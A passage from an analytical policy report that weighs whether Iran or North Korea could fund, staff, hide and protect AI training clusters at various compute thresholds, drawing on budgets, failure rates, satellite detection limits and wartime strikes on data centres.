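Iran is much richer than North Korea. The US Energy Information Administration estimated its 2023 oil export revenue at a little over $50 billion, about eight times the Binance haul, and Iran earns oil revenue every year. At $80,000 per H100-equivalent, a 10^26 cluster would cost about 5 per cent of one year's revenue, and a 10^27 cluster about half.

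Iran does not receive the full value of its oil exports, because it sells most of them to China at a discount and middlemen take a share. Some of the payment stays in China in yuan, which sanctions make difficult to use elsewhere. That money is still well suited to buying Huawei accelerators, or smuggled Nvidia ones from Chinese dealers.

Recorded Future collected figures for Iran's AI budget that range from $50 million to $100 million, all tiny beside the country's oil income. Some of the spread may come from the large gap between the rial's official and open-market exchange rates. The highest figure would buy about 1,250 H100-equivalents at $80,000 each, or more if Iran put bare chips in an existing building.

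| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at $80,000 per H100-equivalent | Multiple of Iran's largest AI budget figure | Share of Iran's 2023 oil revenue | Share of North Korea's $1.85 billion in bitcoin and ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $26 million | 0.3 | 0.05% | 1.4% |
| 10^25 | $260 million | 2.6 | 0.5% | 14% |
| 10^26 | $2.6 billion | 26 | 5% | 140% |
| 10^27 | $26 billion | 260 | 50% | 1,400% |

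The AI budget is a poor guide to what Iran could afford because it reflects only what the government chose to spend in one year. The Revolutionary Guards control part of the oil trade and have their own money. In 2024 they paid $36.6 million for control of a Chinese satellite, about $10 million more than a 10^24 cluster would cost. The civilian budget would not limit them if they wanted a 10^25 cluster.

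The war has made money tighter, because Iran has to rebuild power stations, factories and military equipment on top of its ordinary spending. At about $1,000 per kilowatt, a normal price for a new gas-fired plant, replacing the 4,200 megawatts of lost generating capacity would cost about $4.2 billion. Repairs should cost less, but the power stations could still easily need as much money as a 10^26 cluster, and voters and factory owners would notice a power shortage sooner than the lack of a cluster.

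It is unclear how far the fighting and the American sanctions of August 2026 have reduced Iran's oil income. Under the harsh assumption that revenue fell by four fifths, to $10 billion a year, a 10^25 cluster would cost 2.6 per cent of it, which a determined government could still afford. A 10^26 cluster would cost a quarter. Iran might pay that much for a nuclear weapon, but it has given no sign that it values AI training so highly.

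### Where money starts to matter

Iran and North Korea both have enough money for a 10^24 training run, and could pay for a 10^25 run if their leaders made it a high enough priority. Even at $160,000 per H100-equivalent, four times the normal price, a 10^25 cluster would cost about $510 million. That is 1 per cent of Iran's 2023 oil revenue and a bit more than a quarter of North Korea's bitcoin and ether from Binance. If either country lacks the accelerators for a run below 10^26, that suggests trouble finding sellers, or other priorities, more than a shortage of money.

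Iran could pay for a 10^26 cluster out of oil income in a normal year, though after the war it would be a painful choice. North Korea would need more than all the bitcoin and ether it has left from the largest cryptocurrency theft in history, even before conversion losses, and would have to give up whatever else it meant to buy. Redbord thinks that cashing out even a small part of the haul would make the theft worthwhile for North Korea. That may be true if the money is for missile parts or copper, but a small part would not pay for a 10^26 cluster. North Korea could fund one with another theft on the scale of Binance, especially one in ether or bitcoin, and Lee's analysts expect further thefts.

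At 10^27 FLOP, money becomes a limit for both countries. The cost, about $26 billion, is between two thirds and nine tenths of North Korea's annual GDP and twice the value of all the cryptocurrency TRM Labs says it has stolen since 2017. Iran would have to spend half of a good year's oil revenue, then keep spending as the frontier advanced. Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates could afford that, but Iran, which is rebuilding its power stations, could not without outside funding.

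## Whether the engineers are there

Neither Iran nor North Korea has publicly carried out a training run near 10^24 FLOP. Both have good programmers, but few can have worked with hundreds of accelerators at once, because neither country has had many. How much this inexperience matters depends on the size of the run and how much of the work AI agents can now do.

### What a large run asks of its engineers

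Engineers who understand distributed systems have to divide the model and its data among the chips so that none sits idle. Others gather the training text, remove duplicates and junk, and choose how much of each kind to use. During the run, someone has to notice when a chip fails or the model stops improving, and restart from the last saved copy.

The technical report on V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, lists about 200 people, roughly 150 of them under research and engineering. Training V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, which comes to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. So about 150 specialists were enough for a training run four times the lowest threshold.

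A smaller run can need far fewer people. In 2022 Meta published OPT-175B, which it had trained on 992 Nvidia A100s, or about 330 H100-equivalents. The paper has 19 authors and does not list the Meta staff who built and maintained the data centre. The run used roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under half of the lowest threshold. The team had to restart it by hand at least 35 times in two months.

Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours, mostly from hardware. The table scales that rate to other cluster sizes, assuming that the team saves a copy of the model every hour and needs an hour to restart.

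| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | Interruptions per day | Interruptions in 90 days | Time spent on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.15 | 14 | 99% |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 1.5 | 140 | 91% |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 15 | 1,400 | 44% |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 150 | 14,000 | Almost none |

A team that recovers slowly from failures loses about 1 per cent of its time with 320 chips and more than half with 32,000. With 320,000, it can't train at all unless it recovers much faster. Meta kept its cluster productive more than 90 per cent of the time, so it lost less than 20 minutes per interruption on average. Smuggled chips of several generations, with no support from Nvidia, would probably fail more often than Meta's did.

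### Iran's researchers

Iran has a large AI research community by the number of papers it publishes. The vice president for science says that the country ranks among the top 12 to 14 in AI "knowledge creation", according to Press TV's *Iran ranks among world's top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026). But an Iranian study cited by Recorded Future found that a fifth of the country's AI papers from 1978 to 2022 had no citations and most had between one and five. The University of Tehran, usually considered the country's best, ranks 201st in the world for AI. Iran's top three universities still match or beat Russia's top three on papers and citations, though China's are far ahead.

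Many of the people these universities train want to leave Iran. In a 2021 report by the Iran Migration Observatory, 44 per cent of graduates and half of the people working in start-ups said they planned to emigrate. They blamed censorship, unpredictable internet rules and low pay. Not everyone who plans to leave does, so these figures probably overstate the loss, but they also date from before the war.

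The government has tried to keep them. In December 2024, Vice President Hossein Afshin announced monthly grants of about 15 million tomans for doctoral students. Recorded Future converts this to $3,564, which is close to the rial's old official rate. At the rate used five months later in bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap* (2025), the grant was worth about $180. Iran Daily reports that Afshin also announced free AI courses for around 2 million students, saying that people who could learn everything at home would be more likely to stay. Recorded courses can teach people to use AI tools but can't give them practice on a cluster.

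Emigration would be a serious problem for an AI industry, but a single project needs only a few hundred people at most. Paying 150 engineers $50,000 a year, a very good salary in Iran, would cost $7.5 million a year, or about 3 per cent of the price of a 10^25 cluster. The state could also recruit Iranians trained abroad. An Iranian university official said in 2022 that 3,000 Iranians were studying in China.

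DeepSeek's example suggests that engineers don't have to study or work abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, traced the careers of its researchers in 2025 and found that more than half had never left China to do either. But DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had owned about 10,000 A100 chips since 2021, so DeepSeek's engineers had years of practice before V3. Iran lacks experienced engineers partly because it lacks chips, and its engineers would probably gain the experience within a year or two of getting them.

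The war has set that back. The strike on Sharif University's computing centre hit a team that had been training Persian models, and internet shutdowns cut researchers off from new papers, code and advice. Iranian programmers had already lost access to GitHub, the main website for sharing code, from 2019 until it obtained an American licence in 2021. A team planning a large run could download what it needed beforehand and work offline. The isolation does more harm to other engineers, who might otherwise have gone on to form such a team. There are no public figures on how many engineers have left since February 2026.

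### The National AI Organization

Iran's government has had trouble deciding who should run its AI programme. President Ebrahim Raisi ordered the creation of a national AI centre in December 2023 but died the following May. In June 2024 the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which answers only to the Supreme Leader, approved the National AI Document, a national strategy, and sent it to 17 bodies, from the armed forces' general staff to the centre that manages the country's seminaries. Recorded Future reports that approving the new organisation involved reviewing 18,000 supporting documents to make sure it was free of Western influence.

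Iran's caretaker president, Mohammad Mokhber, inaugurated the National AI Organization in July 2024 and promised it money from the National Development Fund, according to Iran Daily's *Iran launches National AI Organization*. In December 2024 the cabinet was still drafting the organization's charter. In March 2025 the news agency Tasnim suggested that the government might dissolve it. In May 2025 the vice presidency for science announced a separate headquarters for AI development under its own control.

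On 26 October 2025 Iran's parliament voted to set up a National AI Organization, 15 months after Mokhber had opened one (Eghtesad Online's *Iran to launch national artificial intelligence organization* (2025)). The new body would be independent, under the president's supervision, and would use existing resources, which suggests lawmakers weren't offering new money. The organization had to draft its statute with eight other government bodies within three months of the law taking effect (IMNA's *Iran Establishes Independent National Artificial Intelligence Organization Under Presidential Supervision*).

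This would slow a civilian programme but would not necessarily stop a military one. The Revolutionary Guards have their own university and research organisations and could give one team a cluster and a budget without asking the National AI Organization.

Iran's civilian AI effort seems aimed at applications. In December 2026 President Masoud Pezeshkian called for practical uses of AI to raise productivity, according to Press TV's *Pezeshkian urges practical deployment of AI to boost productivity* (2026). Universities have also built AI assistants for government ministers. The one from K. N. Toosi University of Technology answers the energy ministry's questions using 800 laws and 10,000 documents, the Tehran daily Farhikhtegan reported in August 2025. Building such a tool takes skill with documents and software but doesn't require training a large model. Recorded Future thinks these projects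 take professors away from research.

### Persian language models

Most publicly described Iranian models are foreign ones with extra training in Persian. Part AI, a company in Tehran, has published fine-tuned versions of Google's BERT and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It appears to be the company that Recorded Future also calls the Parth AI Research Center. The center claims more than 150 specialists, about as many as DeepSeek listed under research and engineering.

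Researchers at the University of Tehran published a similar model, PersianMind, in 2024. They took the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, added 10,000 Persian word-pieces to its vocabulary and trained it on about 2 billion word-pieces of Persian text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six FLOP per parameter per word-piece, so PersianMind took

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^19 FLOP,

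about 12,000 times less than the lowest threshold. Meta trained its own 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion word-pieces, or roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the same rule. Simorgh, the Amirkabir University supercomputer, would need about two years to repeat that.

Other Iranian companies offer Persian chatbots, but Recorded Future could not tell whether they had trained their own models or adapted open ones. More than 100 professors and researchers worked on the national AI platform, which Afshin unveiled in March 2025. Its developers used an open-source framework so that it would work even if Iran lost its internet connection. Farhikhtegan (2025) reported that scientists' comments after the launch suggested the country still had a long way to go. TV BRICS's *Iran unveils national AI platform to boost tech infrastructure and data security* (2025) reported another unveiling that August,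 of a national platform for government decision-making.

No public technical report describes a large language model that an Iranian team trained from scratch. The Sharif group may have trained one without publishing it. On the public evidence, Iranian engineers can adapt a model with billions of parameters on a handful of chips, which is useful experience but well short of running 320 chips together for three months.

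### North Korea's universities

North Korean AI research is older than Iran's national programme and much harder to observe from outside. 38 North traces it to the 1990s. The government set up its Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and Kim Il Sung University opened a technology centre in 2014 to work on voice and text recognition, interpretation and data analysis. Many other universities have added AI courses since 2018. Mangyongdae, a company in Pyongyang, employs dozens of researchers, mostly graduates of Kim Il Sung University and Kim Chaek University of Technology, and in 2020 it sold phones with face and voice recognition.

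The published work is competent but small in scale. Two nuclear scientists at Kim Il Sung University used a genetic algorithm, which improves solutions by mutation and selection, to arrange fuel in a reactor. In 2022 a North Korean journal described a battle simulation in which a program trained by reinforcement learning was rewarded for winning, landing a larger share of its shells and surviving longer.

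Ri Jong Hyok, the battle study's lead author, shares his name with a Kim Il Sung University researcher who wrote several papers with Chinese scientists between 2018 and 2020. One of those scientists had ties to the state telecoms company China Unicom. Security Council Resolution 2321, adopted in 2016, requires governments to suspend scientific cooperation with North Korea, except in medicine. In most other fields, a government can allow a project if it judges the work harmless and notifies the Council's sanctions committee. Joint papers on AI may therefore have been lawful, but they gave North Korean researchers a way to learn Chinese methods.

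The same name appears on a 2023 paper about extreme learning machines, which set most of a network's weights at random and calculate only those in the last layer. The method needs very little compute, so it suits a researcher with one old gaming card, but it provides no practice in making many chips work together.

Contest results show that North Korea finds and trains very able students. In 2019 it came fourth at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a team from Kim Chaek University came eighth at the world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest. The Olympiad's organisers disqualified North Korea in 1991 and 2010 over suspected cheating, but the ICPC result is harder to dismiss because the teams compete in one hall under supervision. However, ICPC teams of three solve problems on one computer for five hours, which teaches them little about computing clusters.

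### The IT workers abroad

North Korea's largest known pool of software skill is its IT workers at foreign companies. Flare and IBM X-Force's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* and Fortune (2025) both report thousands of skilled workers.

Tom's Hardware's *North Korean fake IT army of 100,000* gives a far higher number, along with earnings of about $500 million a year, or only $5,000 per worker. According to To Vima's *A Defector Explains the Remote Work Scam*, a defector called Koh said the government had raised each worker's quota to $8,000 during the pandemic. If that quota was monthly, about 5,200 workers could earn the $500 million. The Washington think tank CSIS estimates earnings of $350 million to $800 million in *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, which would take 3,600 to 8,300 workers at that rate. A few thousand workers is more believable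 than 100,000, unless most of the 100,000 are support staff.

Some of North Korea's IT workers aren't programmers. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) follows a recruit who had no technical skills. Her cell chose her for her spoken English so that she could attend interviews and meetings while others did the technical work. But most workers come from elite institutions, according to a South Korean expert quoted by To Vima, so the programmers among them are probably some of the best in the country.

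Accounts from former workers in NK Pro's November 2026 series help explain why so many of these people aren't doing research. Kim and Reddy (2026) write in *Far from home* that overseas IT work offers young North Koreans with technical skills a chance to earn money that few careers at home can match. The series' opening article, *How North Korea turned its tech talent into a global money-making machine*, describes workers getting into some of the world's biggest companies. The government also gives some people no choice. Pocket's *Inside North Korea's Hacker Army* describes a graduate with a master's degree who was writing software for a state agency when the government sent him to China to earn money.

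North Koreans' work as hackers and as app and website programmers is weak evidence of skill in large-scale training. Getting a job through a fraudulent application shows that a worker can pass an interview. Programmers can build and test the parts of an app or website separately, and if one part breaks, the others usually keep working. A hacker needs to find only one weakness in someone else's system. In a training run, though, a small fault in one chip can slow or spoil the whole job. Engineers learn to find such faults by working on clusters, and there is no sign that North Korea has one.

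A worker at a foreign AI company might learn some of this, but the work McKenzie describes was mostly connecting existing AI models to business software for start-ups. American pressure is also making the jobs harder to keep. Reddy (2026) reports in *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* that the Justice Department charged 14 people and seized 187 devices in October 2026. Workers who lose foreign jobs could move to domestic projects.

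North Korea could also reassign developers from foreign jobs. At a quota of $8,000 a month each, moving 150 of its best would cost the state about $14 million a year in lost income, compared with about $260 million for a 10^25 cluster at smugglers' prices. The state has enough talented programmers to staff a project of that size, but they would be learning on the job.

### Whether AI agents fill the gap

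AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, so some people argue that a shortage of engineers no longer limits anyone. To use such agents, a team in Iran or North Korea would have to run an open-weight model on its own chips. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 340 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so one of the 40 servers in a 10^24 cluster could run an agent of that size. Newer open-weight models are considerably better at programming than V3.

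An agent like this could take over much of the work done on a screen. It could write training code from a published recipe, adapt that code to Huawei's chips, filter and deduplicate the training text, run small experiments, monitor the logs, and restart a run after a crash. Ordinary software already did most of the monitoring and restarting in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3 training run needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. Writing such recovery software used to take specialists, and it is the part of their job that an agent could most easily do for an inexperienced team.

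Other tasks still depend on experienced people. Someone has to install the chips and replace cables that fail intermittently. Some faulty chips produce wrong numbers without crashing, and finding them can take weeks. If a model stops improving halfway through an expensive run, someone has to decide whether to wait, change a setting or start again. An AI agent can give advice on all of this, but most of what engineers have learned on clusters of 10,000 chips or more is in private logs at a few companies, so the agent's training data probably covers these problems less well than ordinary programming. Leading laboratories also have experienced engineers who can catch an agent's mistakes, which a team in Tehran or Pyongyang might miss.

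At 10^24 FLOP, engineers are probably not the limit for either country. A run of that size should have a failure only about once a week, a 2022 paper with 19 authors described a run nearly half as big, and AI agents make the job easier. At 10^25, a team from either country could probably succeed, but it would waste a lot of compute. At half the assumed utilisation, the team would need 6,400 chips instead of 3,200, and chips are already harder than engineers for both countries to get.

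Engineering talent is probably still a limit for training runs of 10^26 operations or more. No one in either country is known to have worked on a cluster of 32,000 accelerators, and a team that recovered from failures as slowly as the table assumes would lose more than half its time. AI agents will probably ease this limit as open-weight models improve, but they won't help either state catch up with the leading companies, which have better agents and more chips to run them on.

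An experiment could test these guesses. An AI safety institute or an evaluator such as METR could recruit two teams of good programmers who had never used a cluster, give each 320 H100s and a published recipe, and cut both off from the internet. Only one team would have an open-weight agent. A team of experienced engineers would do the same job for comparison. The organizers would measure the time to a stable run, the share of time lost to failures and the quality of the finished model. At $3 per chip-hour, a month of computing would cost about $700,000 per team. The result would apply most directly to a 10^24 run, because the experiment would miss problems that appear only on much larger clusters.

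Leading developers could help assess larger training runs by publishing the share of interruptions that their AI agents fix without human help. For Iran and North Korea, the most informative evidence would be a paper or leaked log from a stable run on a few hundred accelerators, since a team that can manage such a run has already solved most of the problems of a 10^24 FLOP run.

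## Whether a site could stay hidden and survive attack

North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, and by June 2025 Iran had uranium enriched to nearly weapons grade. Both governments found the parts, money and engineers they needed, even though richer states were trying hard to stop them. Sanctions didn't prevent either nuclear program, which is a reason to doubt that they rule out a training run.

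### How far the nuclear precedent goes

Both countries built the machines for their nuclear programmes themselves. North Korea built its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon in the 1980s from a British design that was already public. Iran got centrifuge designs and parts from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, then learned to make the machines in its own workshops. After that, sanctions could slow Iran's programme but couldn't stop it.

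Neither Iran nor North Korea can make an Nvidia H100. TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that accelerators need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and probably will be for some years. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, points out that nine countries have nuclear weapons but there is only one TSMC and one ASML. Even China struggles to replace TSMC and ASML. Epoch AI estimates that without access to foreign memory, Huawei's output of computing power, already a small fraction of Nvidia's, could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

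Nuclear equipment also ages slowly. The Yongbyon reactor has made plutonium for decades since starting up in 1986. An AI cluster built to match the frontier falls behind within a year or two, though one built to cross a fixed threshold stays useful for as long as its chips last.

How much a state must import each year therefore depends on its goal. Suppose Iran had 320,000 H100-equivalents and wanted to keep pace with the largest machines, which grow about 2.5-fold a year on the slower of Epoch AI's two estimates. It would need about 480,000 more in the first year, nearly three quarters of the median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China through 2025. To keep a 10^24 cluster running, it would need only spares, or 32 chips a year if a tenth of them failed annually.

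Centrifuges also use little electricity. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. At 200 kilowatt-hours a unit, a high estimate even for old centrifuges, this uses 1 gigawatt-hour. A training run of 10^24 operations on Chinese hardware uses about 1.4 gigawatt-hours, and a run of 10^27 uses about 1,400. Iran could put an enrichment plant inside a mountain partly because the plant needed little power and gave off little heat.

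A finished model would be easier to preserve than a nuclear arsenal, because each bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, while a model is a file that can be copied. Even a large model fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a state copied the weights off the site every day during training, an attack could destroy its machines, but the state would lose at most a day of training progress.

Training a model is also much quicker than building a bomb. North Korea took 20 years to get from its reactor to its first nuclear test, while a training run lasts about three months once the chips are in place. The 2015 nuclear agreement tried to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb to give other governments time to react. Brundage thinks the warning for some dangerous steps in AI could be as short as hours or minutes, though he stresses that nobody knows. A government with 320 H100s already working on legal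 projects could start a forbidden 10^24 FLOP run without buying anything.

The nuclear precedent is thus a decent guide to a 10^24 run, which needs a few hundred imported parts and an ordinary building, but a poor one to a 10^27 run, because neither nuclear programme depended on importing hundreds of thousands of items a year that the country could not make.

### Detection by size

The four site sizes in the table, from 0.45 to 450 megawatts, are based on American hardware at 1.4 kilowatts per H100. Chinese hardware would make each site about 50% larger and a little easier to find.

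| Site | H100s | Run in 90 days | Cooling visible from above | Detection, according to published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 MW | 320 | 10^24 FLOP | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Unlikely by satellite |
| 4.5 MW | 3,200 | 10^25 FLOP | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | Unreliable by satellite |
| 45 MW | 32,000 | 10^26 FLOP | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Likely, unless the state hides it well |
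| 450 MW | 320,000 | 10^27 FLOP | A whole campus of cooling equipment | Very likely, even with concealment |

Analysts look for cooling equipment because almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. Modern AI data centres need so much of this equipment that it extends outside the buildings or onto the roof, where researchers can count the units and their fans, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines satellite images with news, permits and company disclosures to estimate a site's power and computing capacity. Images can also be more reliable than the owner's statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found activity at sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee that did not match what the companies had announced.

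Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites only above about 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt building might cover only 2,000 square metres, but it would have the tall cooling towers usually found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have such towers, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A 1-megawatt building needs only air-cooled chillers, like those on hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container cooled by the kind of air conditioning found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

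An automated classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 gave results in line with this. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a very small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this single open analysis. Intelligence agencies have better cameras and can probably do better.

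A site at the 10-megawatt limit, which satellites might miss, could exceed two of the three compute thresholds that laws and proposals use. Ten megawatts would power about 7,000 H100s, which could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. In a year, they would perform 9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost enough to cross California's threshold.

These results come mostly from rich countries, where large air conditioners are common. Iran is similar, at least in its cities. In North Korea, where power is scarce, a building that ran its cooling day and night would look odd to an analyst who happened to examine it. North Korea also has far fewer large modern buildings to search.

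Thermal satellites measure heat directly. SatVu, a company that sells thermal images, told DataCentreNews UK that it can record activity by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and that a future group of satellites could revisit a place up to 20 times a day. These are a vendor's claims, and they don't include the smallest heat source SatVu can detect in a warm city.

Building underground or underwater hides a data centre, but the site must still get rid of its heat. Removing 45 megawatts with water that warms by 10 degrees takes about one cubic metre of water a second, the flow of a small river. Removing 0.45 megawatts takes about 11 litres a second, which nobody would notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) accepts that outside methods would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers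 Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Orion AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether anyone could deploy underwater data centres at the scale that frontier training requires. Neither Iran nor North Korea is publicly known to have built one, and learning how would add to the problems of a team that had never run a large cluster on land.

Electricity use is a weaker signal for small sites. Iran's own grid company, with full access to its meters and lines, has still not found most of the country's illegal miners, and a 0.45-megawatt cluster would use about as much power as nine of their average sites. A foreign agency without that access would do worse. A 45-megawatt site needs its own high-voltage connection or a small power station, and both show up on satellite images. A 450-megawatt site needs a large power station. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements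 About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) raises the possibility of covert generation, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, but neither Iran nor North Korea has such a ship.

Purchases also leave a trail, which investigators can follow without knowing where the site is. Baker and colleagues note that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and that suppliers' records could help to reveal a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Much of the rest probably belongs to smaller companies, which leaves perhaps a million chips that no public source can trace. A 10^27 run needs about a third of that number, so global counts alone can't exclude a hidden cluster of any size in the table. But to supply a run that large, a seller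 would have to divert nearly a third of the untraced chips to one poor and closely watched country. A 10^24 run would need only about one in 3,000 of them.

People who know about a hidden site could also expose it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) lists AI researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among those who know that a data centre exists. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of giving the secret away, the chance of exposure would be 18 per cent for a project with 20 people and 87 per cent for one with 200. The 1 per cent is invented, but the calculation shows why small teams keep secrets better. Scher and colleagues also expect whistleblowers to come forward, because governments would only sign such an agreement if fear of AI were widespread. That reasoning doesn't apply to Iran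 or North Korea, which would be outside the agreement and treat informants as traitors.

Foreign intelligence services have found secret sites in both countries. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before it was working. In 2009 the American, British and French governments announced that Iran was building another inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. North Korea kept a secret better. Satellites had photographed one building at Yongbyon many times, but outsiders learned what it contained only in 2010, when the North Koreans showed a visiting American scientist the centrifuges inside.

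The best recent evidence that a site could stay hidden comes from Isfahan. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, about a new enrichment plant there. The inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), 17 months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a network of tunnels that the bombers targeted. The American and Israeli governments may know more than the IAEA.

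If Iran or North Korea already had the chips, it could probably finish a 10^24 FLOP training run without anyone outside noticing. A 10^25 run has perhaps an even chance of staying hidden, and procurement is the most likely way it would be discovered. At 10^26, the chance of staying hidden in Iran is about one in five, and at 10^27 it is close to zero in either country.

### What happened to Iran's protected sites

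In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days. They destroyed or badly damaged all three uranium-enrichment plants known to be working, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). One was Fordow, which Iran had put under tens of metres of rock to protect it from air attack. The United States hit it with its largest conventional bombs.

The strikes on Iran's nuclear sites left its highly enriched uranium unaccounted for. Iran has not told inspectors what happened to it, and the IAEA's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the strikes had not damaged. If inspectors can lose track of a few hundred kilograms of closely monitored uranium, they could certainly lose track of a hard drive with a trained model on it. Attackers can stop a training run before it finishes, but they can't expect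 to destroy the finished model.

A new war began on 28 February 2026, and American and Israeli forces struck nuclear facilities again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). This time the attacks also targeted computing sites. On 11 March a missile, apparently fired by American or Israeli forces, hit a Tehran data centre belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah (NDTV, *Why Iran's drone strikes on data centres signal a new war frontier*). On 6 April a strike hit Sharif University's computing centre. A professor there told AP that all the university's web services were down and called it "a purely academic institution" (*Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems*, 2026). Israel said it was attacking alleged military infrastructure inside universities, The New Arab reports. The university's president counted more than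 thirty educational and academic institutions hit in five weeks.

No source establishes that the attackers bombed the Sharif centre because of its AI work, and its role in Persian-language models may have been incidental to the attack. The motive hardly matters to someone planning a training site, since a known computing centre in Tehran did not survive six weeks of war.

Data centres are also much easier to disable than enrichment plants. Their chillers stand outdoors, and a data centre that loses them has to shut down within minutes. A 10^25 cluster would cost about $260 million at smugglers' prices, while a cruise missile costs around $2 million.

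### Iran's attacks on data centres

Iran itself has shown that data centres are vulnerable to attack. Before dawn on 1 March 2026, its drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). All three went offline (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026), and the outages affected banks and payment services. RUSI calls the attacks the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure.

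Amazon advised its customers to move their work to data centres outside the war zone. A state with only one secret cluster would have nowhere to move its training run.

RUSI thinks that Iran chose the sites to harm the Gulf states and American companies, to learn how much the American military relied on them, and to disrupt daily life. On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards named 18 technology companies as targets (bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026)). Two days later they said they had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain (bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026)). The Financial Times separately reported a strike on Amazon in Bahrain on 1 April, according to NDTV, but the Oracle strike rests on Iranian claims. On 3 April a Guards general published a video threatening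 OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, Small Wars Journal reports.

Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, renewed the threat on 30 November 2026, telling CNN that Iran would attack American companies' data centres under construction in the region if Washington resumed military action (Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*). He predicted a crisis worse than that of 1929. Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, finds no evidence for damage on that scale, since the Gulf states have shown they can intercept missiles and drones and about half of the global data centre market will be in the United States by 2030. Still, the March strikes make it credible that Iran could damage individual sites.

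The fighting has not fully ended. A ceasefire in April led to an interim deal in June, but by mid-July the two sides were exchanging strikes again and the United States had reimposed its naval blockade (Gambrell, 2026, *US, Iran ceasefire unravels*). By 3 December American forces had redirected 163 commercial ships, and Iran was reporting that tankers had struck mines (CBS News, *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*). The next day Donald Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" (CBS News, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*).

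Anyone building a cluster in Iran now would have to assume that the war could resume during construction or training. The blockade makes it harder to import transformers, generators and other heavy equipment, though a few hundred accelerators could arrive in one aircraft. The war has also worsened the country's power shortages.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that rival powers would threaten to sabotage each other's projects to stop any one of them from building an AI strong enough to dominate the rest, and that this threat would hold them all back. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

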